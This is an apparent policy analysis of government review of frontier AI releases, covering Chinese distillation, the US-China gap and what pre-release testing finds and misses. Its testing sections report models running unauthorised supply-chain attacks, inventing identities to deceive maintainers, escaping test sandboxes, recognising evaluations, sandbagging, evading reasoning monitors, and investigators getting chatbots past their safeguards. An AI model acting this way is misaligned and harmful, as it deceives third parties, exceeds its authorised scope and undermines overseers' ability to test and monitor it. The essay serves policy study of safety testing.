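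Some of the help Chinese developers get from American models doesn't depend on when those models are released. CNAS (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists three ways Chinese developers make up for having fewer chips: they get more computing power by smuggling chips, making their own and renting machines abroad; they spy on American companies; and they distil American models without permission. A spy can steal an unreleased model, so a delay doesn't slow espionage and may give the thief more time. But a developer can distil a model only if it can send the model prompts or buy answers from someone who can.

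Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Anthropic had counted more than 16 million exchanges, through over 24,000 accounts, that it judged to be distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of these and concentrated on programming tasks in which the model works by itself with software tools. By September, Anthropic was reporting that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. The FBI, the NSA and CISA also accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation that month, according to The Korea Times.

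These counts show that distillation is common, but they don't measure how much it improves a model. They also come mainly from Anthropic, which competes with the firms it accuses and has asked Congress to outlaw the practice. A DeepSeek experiment gives a better idea of the effect. Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. However, DeepSeek owned both models and could use the stronger one's full reasoning. A developer trying to build a frontier model from a rival's answers has a harder task.

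Several specialists think distillation explains only part of China's progress. Kyle Chan told a House committee that it can improve models only to a limited extent. Beren, who works at Zyphra, an AI developer that also distils other models, gives a reason in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026). He says developers use distilled examples mostly to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks with answers that a program can check. He attributes the large gains to that later stage, which takes a developer's own computing power. If he is right, a month-old American model may prepare a Chinese model almost as well as a new one would.

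Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the effect of the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described "very mixed". Much distillation uses a strong model to clean and improve data that a developer already has. Several models can do this, so delaying the release of one would make little difference.

Dependence on American models also varies between companies. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that independent start-ups distil because they lack good data, while developers inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business. It noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the large companies distilling, but in September Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign of 151 million exchanges, far larger than any start-up's. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of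 TikTok's owner ByteDance, banned the company's AI division from distilling outside models, partly because he thought copying Claude would help the company catch up but not get ahead.

Distillation is only one form of what ChinaTalk calls "drafting". A follower can also use methods that an American developer has already shown to work, and can wait for training material to get cheaper. Suppliers sell the newest reinforcement learning environments to leading developers at a premium, and often sell them more widely at lower prices months later. But reviewing finished models would not delay those sales, and research ideas also spread before any release, when researchers talk to each other or change jobs.

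### Testing the Institute for Progress estimate

To estimate how much Chinese developers gain, ChinaTalk relies on figures from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The institute's reasoning, as the essay reports it, has three steps:

1. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the leading Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad.
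2. Going by how abilities have grown with computing power in the past, a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of about 13 months.
3. Experiments such as DeepSeek's suggest that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months.

The remainder is 6.5 months, which matches 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, which says the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did 6.5 months earlier. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft has made a similar estimate, and told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation.

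Each step could be wrong by enough to change the answer, which makes the agreement less reassuring. For example, the ratio of computing power is uncertain, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold advantage rather than a 16-fold one. If every doubling of computing power raises abilities by the same amount, each of the four doublings in a 16-fold advantage is worth 3.25 months. A tenfold advantage is about 3.3 doublings, or 10.8 months, so distillation would need to recover only about 4.3 months to leave the observed gap of 6.5 months.

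The conversion from computing power into months is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast the frontier advances. A 16-fold advantage equals 13 months only if each year's progress matches what a 13-fold increase in computing power would achieve. Developers could reach that rate if each year they used a little over four times as much computing power and made their algorithms three times as efficient. If progress sped up to the equivalent of a 25-fold increase each year, the same advantage would equal only about 10 months.

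A further problem is that computing power determines what a developer can build, so the 13 months should describe the internal gap. If that gap is nine months, as ChinaTalk suggests, everything Chinese developers do to catch up recovers about four months instead of 6.5. Yet ChinaTalk leans toward a value for drafting somewhat above 6.5 months, because drafting includes more than distillation. Both estimates can hold only if the lead without drafting is more than 15 months.

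The calculation also assumes that Chinese and American developers use their chips equally well. Chinese developers have found important ways to save computing power, and if they were consistently more efficient, they would need less help from American models to stay close. ChinaTalk doubts that they are, because developers with more chips can run more experiments and because American companies can copy Chinese methods.

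Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* supports the view that followers can't fully make up for a large shortage of chips. Even a developer that understood a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep advancing in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) still use more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so they evidently can't just copy a finished method.

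### What a delay does to each gap

A simple model shows why the size of the followers' dependence matters. Let G be the public gap in months, d the number of months by which American releases slip, and f the share of that slip that followers lose as well. American developers keep working on their next models during the delay. Then

public gap after the delay = G − (1 − f)d

growth in the internal gap = fd

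If Chinese developers learn nothing from released models, f is 0 and they gain the whole month. If they always release a fixed time after the Americans, f is 1 and their releases slip by a month too. The table uses a public gap of seven months, and its numbers are only illustrative.

| Share lost by followers (f) | Public gap after a 1-month delay | Growth in internal gap | Public gap after a 6-month delay | Growth in internal gap |
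|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | None | 1 month | None |
| 0.5 | 6.5 months | 0.5 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 1 | 7 months | 1 month | 7 months | 6 months |

In this model, a delay never narrows the internal gap, and it widens that gap if followers depend on released models at all. A delay narrows the public gap unless followers depend entirely on released models. Someone worried about which country can build the most powerful AI could therefore accept a delay that someone worried about sales would oppose.

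ChinaTalk's main example assumes that f is close to 1. It argues that if drafting is worth about six months of progress to China, and American developers hold their models for six extra months, Chinese developers lose about six months of fresh models and the balance may hardly change. But losing six months of fresh models isn't the same as losing six months of progress, because Chinese developers would still have the older American models and would continue their own research.

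The institute's figures suggest that f is nearer 0.5. If a follower would be 13 months behind without help, and learning from released models halves that gap, then a one-month delay in release sets the follower back half a month. With a tenfold advantage in computing power instead of a 16-fold one, the same reasoning gives about 0.4. If Beren is right that older models serve almost as well, f could be even lower. Nobody has measured f, and it probably depends on the length of the delay, since a developer can make do with older models more easily for a few weeks than for half a year.

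The effect does not build up from one model to the next. If every American model comes out a month late and f is 0.5, the public gap falls from 7 months to 6.5 and stays there. Review delayed GPT-5.6 by at most 13 days, and the same delay for every model would leave a public gap of at least 6.6 months, even with no drafting.

The model leaves out lost revenue, which could slow American research if developers had to buy fewer chips. On the institute's scale, a developer that permanently lost half its computing power would fall back by 3.25 months, and one that lost a tenth by about two weeks. Astral Codex Ten guesses that the safety rules under discussion would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. If that means 2 percent less computing power, the setback would be about three days. These losses would narrow the internal gap, so a delay that caused developers to cut spending sharply could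 still help China overall.

### How defences against distillation change the calculation

As American companies get better at preventing distillation, Chinese developers depend less on released models, so a delay helps them catch up more. If defences reduce f from 0.5 to 0.1, a month's delay narrows the public gap by 0.9 months instead of 0.5.

But good defences should also lengthen the lead. Suppose a follower would be 13 months behind without help, and the defences let it recover only a tenth of that gap. The American lead would eventually grow to 11.7 months, and a month's delay would cut it to 10.8 months. Without the defences, the same delay would cut a 6.5-month lead to 6 months. The Americans lose one thirteenth of their lead in both cases, but keep a much longer lead with the defences. A delay does more harm soon after the defences are introduced, when followers no longer slow down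 with the Americans but have not yet fallen further behind.

Developers began strengthening their defences against distillation in the second half of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect accounts that are collecting answers to train other models. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has also begun charging for requests that its model refuses, which makes failed attempts expensive. Anthropic says that early evidence shows distillers collecting 90 to 99 percent less data, and that the measures might cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI's testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts and now do so in less than 1 percent.

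A 90 percent cut in data need not reduce f by 90 percent, since a distiller can keep the most useful prompts and drop the rest. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its measures. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of Chinese resellers that provide access to Claude through foreign computers, some of which sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning also protects its programming ability less than its mathematical ability, because customers can see each action the model takes when it edits files or runs tests on their machines. A rival can train on those actions and check the resulting code.

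CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* concludes that the United States probably can't stop distillation completely and should instead cut Chinese developers off from American computing power. That would hinder the parts of their training that distillation can't replace. It would also make them depend more on the distillation they can still do, which would raise f again.

Over several years, closing off American models could strengthen the Chinese developers it is meant to hold back. Hindustan Times warns that American companies may come to regret it. If Chinese developers can no longer copy American models, more of them may follow ByteDance and build the data and research methods they need to lead. A long delay in American releases would give them the same incentive.

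### China's own rules before release

China's requirement of a security assessment and registration comes mainly from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. The requirement covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general-purpose chatbots.

A technical standard from 2024 sets out the assessment. The company, or an assessor it hires, draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set that it should answer. The standard lists 31 risks, including threats to "core socialist values", discrimination and breaches of privacy. It mostly covers what a model says, unlike the tests that CAISI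 and UK AISI run.

The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, and exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to that public. Under this wording, publishing a model's weights for download does not by itself require a filing. A company in Texas could therefore be running a new Chinese model before its developer has permission to offer it in a public chatbot in Shanghai. The developer still has a reason to file, because under the 2024 standard, Chinese companies that build public services on someone else's model are supposed to use a registered one. Officials can also pressure a company informally, regardless of the measures.

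The Chinese rules therefore do little to offset the delay that American developers face in foreign markets. They can hold up a Chinese developer's app at home, but foreign customers mostly want the weights, or access through a host outside China. The American framework also exempts open weights, so in foreign markets, government review delays only closed American models.

### Why users choose Chinese open weights

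Chinese open-weight models are now popular well beyond China. Mozilla looked at the ten models that handled the most text in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. Eight had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those. But closed models took 96 percent of what OpenRouter's customers spent on models between May and September 2025, according to the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. The two figures are from different years, but they are compatible because cheap models can handle most of the text and still bring in little revenue. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

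Price is the most common explanation for the popularity of Chinese open-weight models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) says that any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, so hosts compete until the price is close to the cost of computing. A closed model has one owner, which can charge more. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, also points to permissive licences and steep discounts on the developers' own services.

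How much a customer saves by using a Chinese or open model depends on what they would otherwise buy. Mozilla reports that the best open model cost 60 percent as much as the leading closed one and scored three points lower on a general index. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability. DeepSeek cost less on five of seven sets of tasks, with results ranging from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. So part of the apparent Chinese discount is the usual price gap between the best model and a slightly older or smaller one.

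Some users also want the control of running a model on their own computers, but this is harder with the largest models. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scores about 10 points below the leader, a larger gap than the four-month average lag suggests. Most users of the largest open models therefore depend on a hosting company, but they can switch if it raises its prices or shuts down.

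The Manhattan Institute adds that developers can't plan around American open models, because companies release them occasionally and without a schedule. It proposes letting AI companies that commit to regular open releases cooperate on security without risking an antitrust case. As part of this plan for competing with China, each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release.

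None of these reasons is the late release of a closed American model. The timing also suggests other causes, since the USCC paper described the worldwide spread of Chinese models in March 2026, three months before the White House first asked a company to limit a release. Customers who want the most capable model have little reason to turn to China during a short delay, because the next best model usually comes from another American company. In mid-September, for example, Kimi K3 was behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that American developers would lose some revenue through later releases, but that this revenue would not necessarily go to Chinese developers.

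A delay could still lead some undecided buyers to choose a Chinese model. If all American models wait, a Chinese model that costs half as much comes closer to the best one available. In the illustration above, a one-month delay brings it closer by between zero and one month. It would become the best model on the market only if the delay closed the whole public gap, which would take at least seven months.

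Customers have a stronger reason to leave when they suddenly lose a model, as in the Fable shutdown, than when a release is late. A bank or hospital that wants to avoid another sudden loss may accept a less capable model whose weights it can download, and may keep using that model long after American releases are back on schedule.

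## What tests before release find and miss

Any delay from review is easier to justify if testers tell a developer something it didn't know and the developer then changes the model or its safeguards. Government testers have produced many new findings, but tracing a change in a release to one of them is harder because few public accounts give the dates of both the finding and the repair.

### From finding to repair

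SecureBio is a private organisation that tests models for biological risks. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that OpenAI gave it access to the model on October 26, and that it delivered its first findings four days later. An early variant, run without OpenAI's separate biological filters, rarely refused a set of dangerous requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them, and released the model on November 17, 22 days after SecureBio got access. The flaw alone would probably not have endangered the public, since every variant with the full safeguards refused the requests. But the fix restored a second layer of protection in case someone got past the filters.

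CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 is limited evidence for testing before release. According to OpenAI, CAISI used its early access to learn how the system was built, but attacked the product only after release. Its experts found two flaws that they first thought an attacker couldn't use, then combined them with an attack that hijacked the AI agent. The combination worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the computer systems open to the agent and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem quickly, but the public was already using the product.

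The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Companies improved their safeguards partly through their own work and partly in response to the institute's reports, and the figure doesn't separate the two.

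The largest changes to releases in 2026 followed developers' own tests. OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that its internal evaluations and expert assessments could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra. The company then paused work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope. Careful developers can evidently find serious problems without a government's help, but less careful ones might miss them.

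### The cyber tests that models outgrew

UK AISI's most detailed results concern cyberattacks. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. In the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of the model did better on that range a month later and also completed the industrial range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck on Cooling Tower's ordinary office systems and never reached the industrial ones.

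The institute then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate corporate, management and research networks, with encrypted or signed traffic and software that monitors for attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberately built way in. A model started without login details and had to gain administrative control of the research network.

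Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke it in all 12 of its attempts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it finished, and that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. By the Wilson interval, 12 successes in 12 attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as 76 percent, so luck does not explain the improvement over Sol. The typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

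The conditions favoured the models. UK AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network. One important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

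| Model | Test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 32-step corporate range | 3 of 10 attempts | UK AISI |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 32-step corporate range | 6 of 10 attempts | Shah |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Industrial range | 3 of 10 attempts | Shah |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | No successes | Mathur |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed attempts | Mathur |
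| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 attempts | Mathur |

UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared on December 1, 89 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and 14 days after it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute may have shared its findings with OpenAI privately before then. But OpenAI had already put GPT-6 Astra in its highest cyber risk category at release. A private tester had also examined that model on current commercial software and hardware, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measured a sharp increase in the model's abilities.

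OpenAI therefore probably learned little about the general level of danger from the Zero Energy result, which was more useful to everyone else. The NCSC advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, take old systems offline, and treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. A government can give such advice without delaying a release.

### Attacks that nobody had asked for

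A different test by UK AISI produced a result that one would not have predicted from OpenAI's own figures. The institute gave models a simulated security exercise and checked whether they attacked software outside the exercise's scope. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker inserts malicious code into software that other people's programs rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. UK AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

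Astra invented identities to deceive the simulated developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, but the model still occasionally completed an attack on targets outside that scope. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

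OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra's behaviour set off about half as many serious warnings as Sol's. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol.

Both results can be correct. OpenAI used everyday programming tasks, in which serious misbehaviour was rare, while UK AISI gave the models a hacking task without the usual filters. Someone who had seen only OpenAI's comparison would have expected Astra to do better than Sol in UK AISI's exercise too, but it did much worse. This is the best evidence that government testers can find something important that a developer's main figures don't show.

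UK AISI tested Astra before its release, but the finding did not stop OpenAI from releasing the model on September 3. UK AISI published the result on September 28. The released model had extra protections, including automatic monitoring for misbehaviour whenever Astra uses tools for a customer. OpenAI had already built a similar system for its own staff after the Hugging Face break-in, so it might have added this one without UK AISI's test.

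### Too little time and too few runs

Government testers can use only the tests they already have when a model arrives. Zero Energy took five months to build, so no agency could have built it during a 30-day review. Runs also take time, and GPT-6 Astra's typical successful run lasted nearly 43 hours. Testers can do many runs at once, but if they discover a mistake like the one in the router's settings, they have to repeat every run.

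A small number of runs will usually miss a rare failure. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of tasks, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tasks is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Astra's 34 serious warnings in 54,218 tasks amount to about one in every 1,600 tasks. Testers who ran 122 tasks of the same kind would have had a 7 percent chance of seeing even one, and would have needed about 1,100 tasks for an even chance. If customers ran a million such tasks, about 630 would go seriously wrong. UK AISI could find Astra's supply-chain attacks in a short test because it had designed a situation in which they were common.

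It knew what to look for because of an accident in its own laboratory in July, when a model had tried a similar attack on real software. UK AISI considers past incidents a valuable guide to testing new models, but it says finding kinds of failure not seen in earlier models is still an "urgent and open technical question".

### Models that recognise a test

UK AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its Astra result. A model may notice signs that its surroundings are artificial and behave differently.

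Clues that reveal a test environment are hard to remove. In April 2026, UK AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, into a closed test environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. In its document on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, as Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

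Suppose a model recognises the test in a share *a* of runs and always behaves well when it does. If it would otherwise misbehave at a rate *r*, testers observe

observed rate = (1 − a) × r

If Astra had recognised half of the simulations and behaved well in those, its true rate of supply-chain attacks would have been 58 percent instead of 29. But a model might instead attack because it believes that nothing around it is real, in which case it would misbehave less often on live systems. Neither UK AISI nor OpenAI can yet say how much of the 29.2 percent came from that belief.

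The problem is worse when testers find nothing. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case. That is reassuring if the models believed the work was real, but a model that recognised the test and wanted to hide its intentions would have produced the same result.

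A model could also do badly on a test on purpose to hide an ability. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when testers told it to, but has not reported that the model does so on its own. Many developers and testers check a model's written reasoning for signs of this, but Astra has more control over its reasoning than Sol and is less likely to write anything incriminating. Rost argues that even full access to a model's parameters and training records doesn't solve the problem, which would limit what a government could gain by forcing companies to hand them over.

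A model can cheat on a test by exploiting a mistake in it, and a reviewer who sees only the score may then overestimate the model's hacking skill. UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

### Products that change and risks left out

The model that testers examine is only part of what people eventually use. Twenty-six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, on September 29, OpenAI added a section to the model's safety document about "dots", agents that use Astra to carry out tasks and run all the time. The model is the same, but an agent that never stops has more chances to make a mistake and more time to pursue a goal in ways nobody intended. A review of the original product doesn't cover these risks unless the testers thought to run the model this way.

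Users can change open-weight models much more. In October, UK AISI published a study of open-weight protein models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. This was an effective safeguard, but it did not necessarily survive further training. Testers therefore need to find out how easily someone could undo a safeguard, as well as whether it works at release.

American review also concentrates on cyberattacks. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra is its first released model to reach its "High" level for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to help develop better AI. A model with that ability but weak hacking skills would fall outside the June order, which covers only cyber abilities. UK AISI works on a wider range of dangers, including sabotage, persuasion and biological weapons, but for specific new models it has published fewer results on these dangers than on cyber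 abilities.

### The GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested four chatbots in the spring of 2026 without telling their developers. It published the results on November 18. According to MeriTalk, the chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and investigators randomly assigned two of them to a scenario involving an explosive device and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid. Each chatbot provided usable information in less than 12 hours of testing.

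Each of the four chatbots at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got around this. One company told the GAO that, of the more than 300 prompts they discussed, a third had produced harmless answers, a third had been refused, and the rest had been redirected towards something safer. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that outside experts then confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect.

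The investigators put the plans together themselves from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. Anthropic objected that the GAO had not measured what the investigators could have done without a chatbot, so the tests don't show how much the chatbots helped. The GAO agreed with the company that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the four chatbots. Each chatbot succeeded in its only attempt, so the Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 21 to 100 percent.

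Even so, four tests are enough to show that determined users could get past the safeguards on these public products in the spring of 2026. The result is less surprising given that UK AISI bypassed the safeguards on every system it tested. OpenAI said its newer GPT-6 Astra refused the prompts behind three ChatGPT answers that had fallen short of its policies. This is an improvement, but a determined user whose first prompts failed would try others.

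The results are much weaker evidence about testing before release. The GAO did not compare models that government testers had examined with models they had not. Physical attacks with explosives or drones are also mostly outside the cyber, chemical and biological risks that CAISI and UK AISI focus on. And if every current model has some weakness, a developer may decide that the remaining risk is acceptable even after testers report one. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, wants to look into more rigorous testing requirements. The GAO's findings support her concern about the chatbots' safeguards, but they don't show whether testing before release would have improved them.

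### Accidents during testing

The agents that reached Hugging Face's systems in July had broken out of one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. Other agents have also done harm too early for a review just before release to have stopped them.

Anthropic has described four incidents of its own, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. In the first three incidents Anthropic disclosed, its models gained access to the systems of three organisations. The company then looked for similar cases by using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts in which a first scan had found signs of internet access. It found no others as serious.

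UK AISI had such an accident too. Its *Incident Report* describes an exercise in late July in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge over 122 runs. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

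In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The institute had given the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and had not told them to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty instruction led an agent to treat going beyond the intended task as the only way to solve the challenge. The unauthorised actions began on July 25, but the institute noticed them only on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. The institute then shut down every run within an hour.

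People outside the developers were already using both models, though not in the unprotected form that UK AISI tested. More government testing would mean more runs like these.

### Starting the review earlier

Supporters of government review can reply that it does not have to wait until a model's release. OpenAI now requires a model in the Astra class to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it, and at first makes the model available only to a limited group inside the company. Government testers could examine the model at the same point. Anthropic has promised to keep a new model out of its research for 14 days, and a government test completed in that time would not delay the research or the public release.

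Earlier review would require more staff. If government testers examined each model three times, during training, before internal use and before release, CAISI's average would rise from 16 assessments a year to 48. Some findings would be out of date by the time the developer finished the model, and testers would have to protect more copies of unreleased models from theft.

Earlier review could also shrink the American lead over China in unreleased models. If officials kept a model from a company's own staff for 30 days, the company could lose up to 30 days of the model's help with programming and experiments.

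Earlier testing would not have prevented the July accidents either, because they happened during tests. Preventing another accident depends more on how developers and government bodies contain the models they are testing. UK AISI now requires its staff to justify giving a model internet access, and is building monitoring that can stop an agent during a test. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI cut off its models' internet access before it resumed training them in the autumn. Restricting internet access makes tests less realistic, since a real attacker could look up information and download tools.

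An agency could inspect such precautions without testing the model, by checking which systems the model can reach, who is watching it and how quickly they can switch it off. This would take less time than measuring everything the model can do, and most of the findings would still apply to the next model.

### Staged release and monitoring as substitutes

A developer can also learn about a model by giving it to a few partners first. Partners use it for real work, so they may find problems that testers did not think to look for. If only selected partners had been using Fable when Amazon's researchers got around its safeguards, Anthropic could have examined the problem without cutting off the public.

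But restricted access is hard to maintain. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) records that unauthorised users reached Mythos through a contractor in April. Each additional partner raises the risk of a leak. If every partner had a 2 percent chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be 33 percent with 20 partners and 87 percent with 100.

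The value of holding back one model also depends on what others have released. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed UK AISI's corporate range in 2 of 10 attempts and scored 71.4 percent on expert tasks, while Mythos Preview scored 68.6 percent on the same tasks. Sceptics quoted by Epoch AI argue that Anthropic may have exaggerated the danger of Mythos, since OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 led to no cyber catastrophe. But the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards, which UK AISI's testers had switched off for their evaluation, and these may have kept attackers from using the model's full abilities.

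Monitoring after release covers far more activity than any test. It can catch a failure that occurs once in 1,600 tasks, which a tester with a few hundred runs would probably miss. The developer can then block the behaviour or suspend the account. But monitoring usually detects harmful behaviour only after it has begun, and it may become less reliable as models improve. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage in tests, the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

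The developer of a closed model can replace part of a long review with a limited release and close monitoring, because it can withdraw the model if something goes wrong. The developer of an open-weight model can also start with selected partners, but once it publishes the weights, it can no longer monitor the model's use or withdraw it.

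## Who controls the review

Even a voluntary review gives officials some power over companies. Officials can finish one company's tests quickly and make a competitor wait, or call a model dangerous because its developer has quarrelled with the president. Opponents of review such as Kristian Stout fear this kind of pressure. Supporters of compulsory testing have to worry that officials will find a serious flaw and keep quiet about it to protect an American company or the president's policy. Both camps therefore care which agency runs the tests, who can dismiss its director and who sees the results.

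### CAISI from April to November 2026

CAISI lost two directors in four months. In April the White House asked Collin Burns to resign days after he had started. Hindustan Times reports that some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, where Burns used to work, though this was their impression and not a stated reason. If they were right, the administration removed CAISI's director over a feud with one of the companies he was supposed to test.

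Hindustan Times also reports that in May White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI until the executive order on review was finished. CAISI kept evaluating models, so the instruction mainly affected what the public was told.

In June, the week after Trump signed the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had argued for giving security more weight when evaluating models. Other officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI sided with CAISI and asked for it to have more money and responsibilities. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the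 president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation, but she didn't explain why CAISI had to stop publishing.

The halt was partial. On July 17 NIST released an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall abilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and its cyber abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. NIST has also listed a later CAISI paper with general guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing. If CAISI publishes the faults of foreign models but not those of American ones, the public can get a misleading comparison even if each report is accurate.

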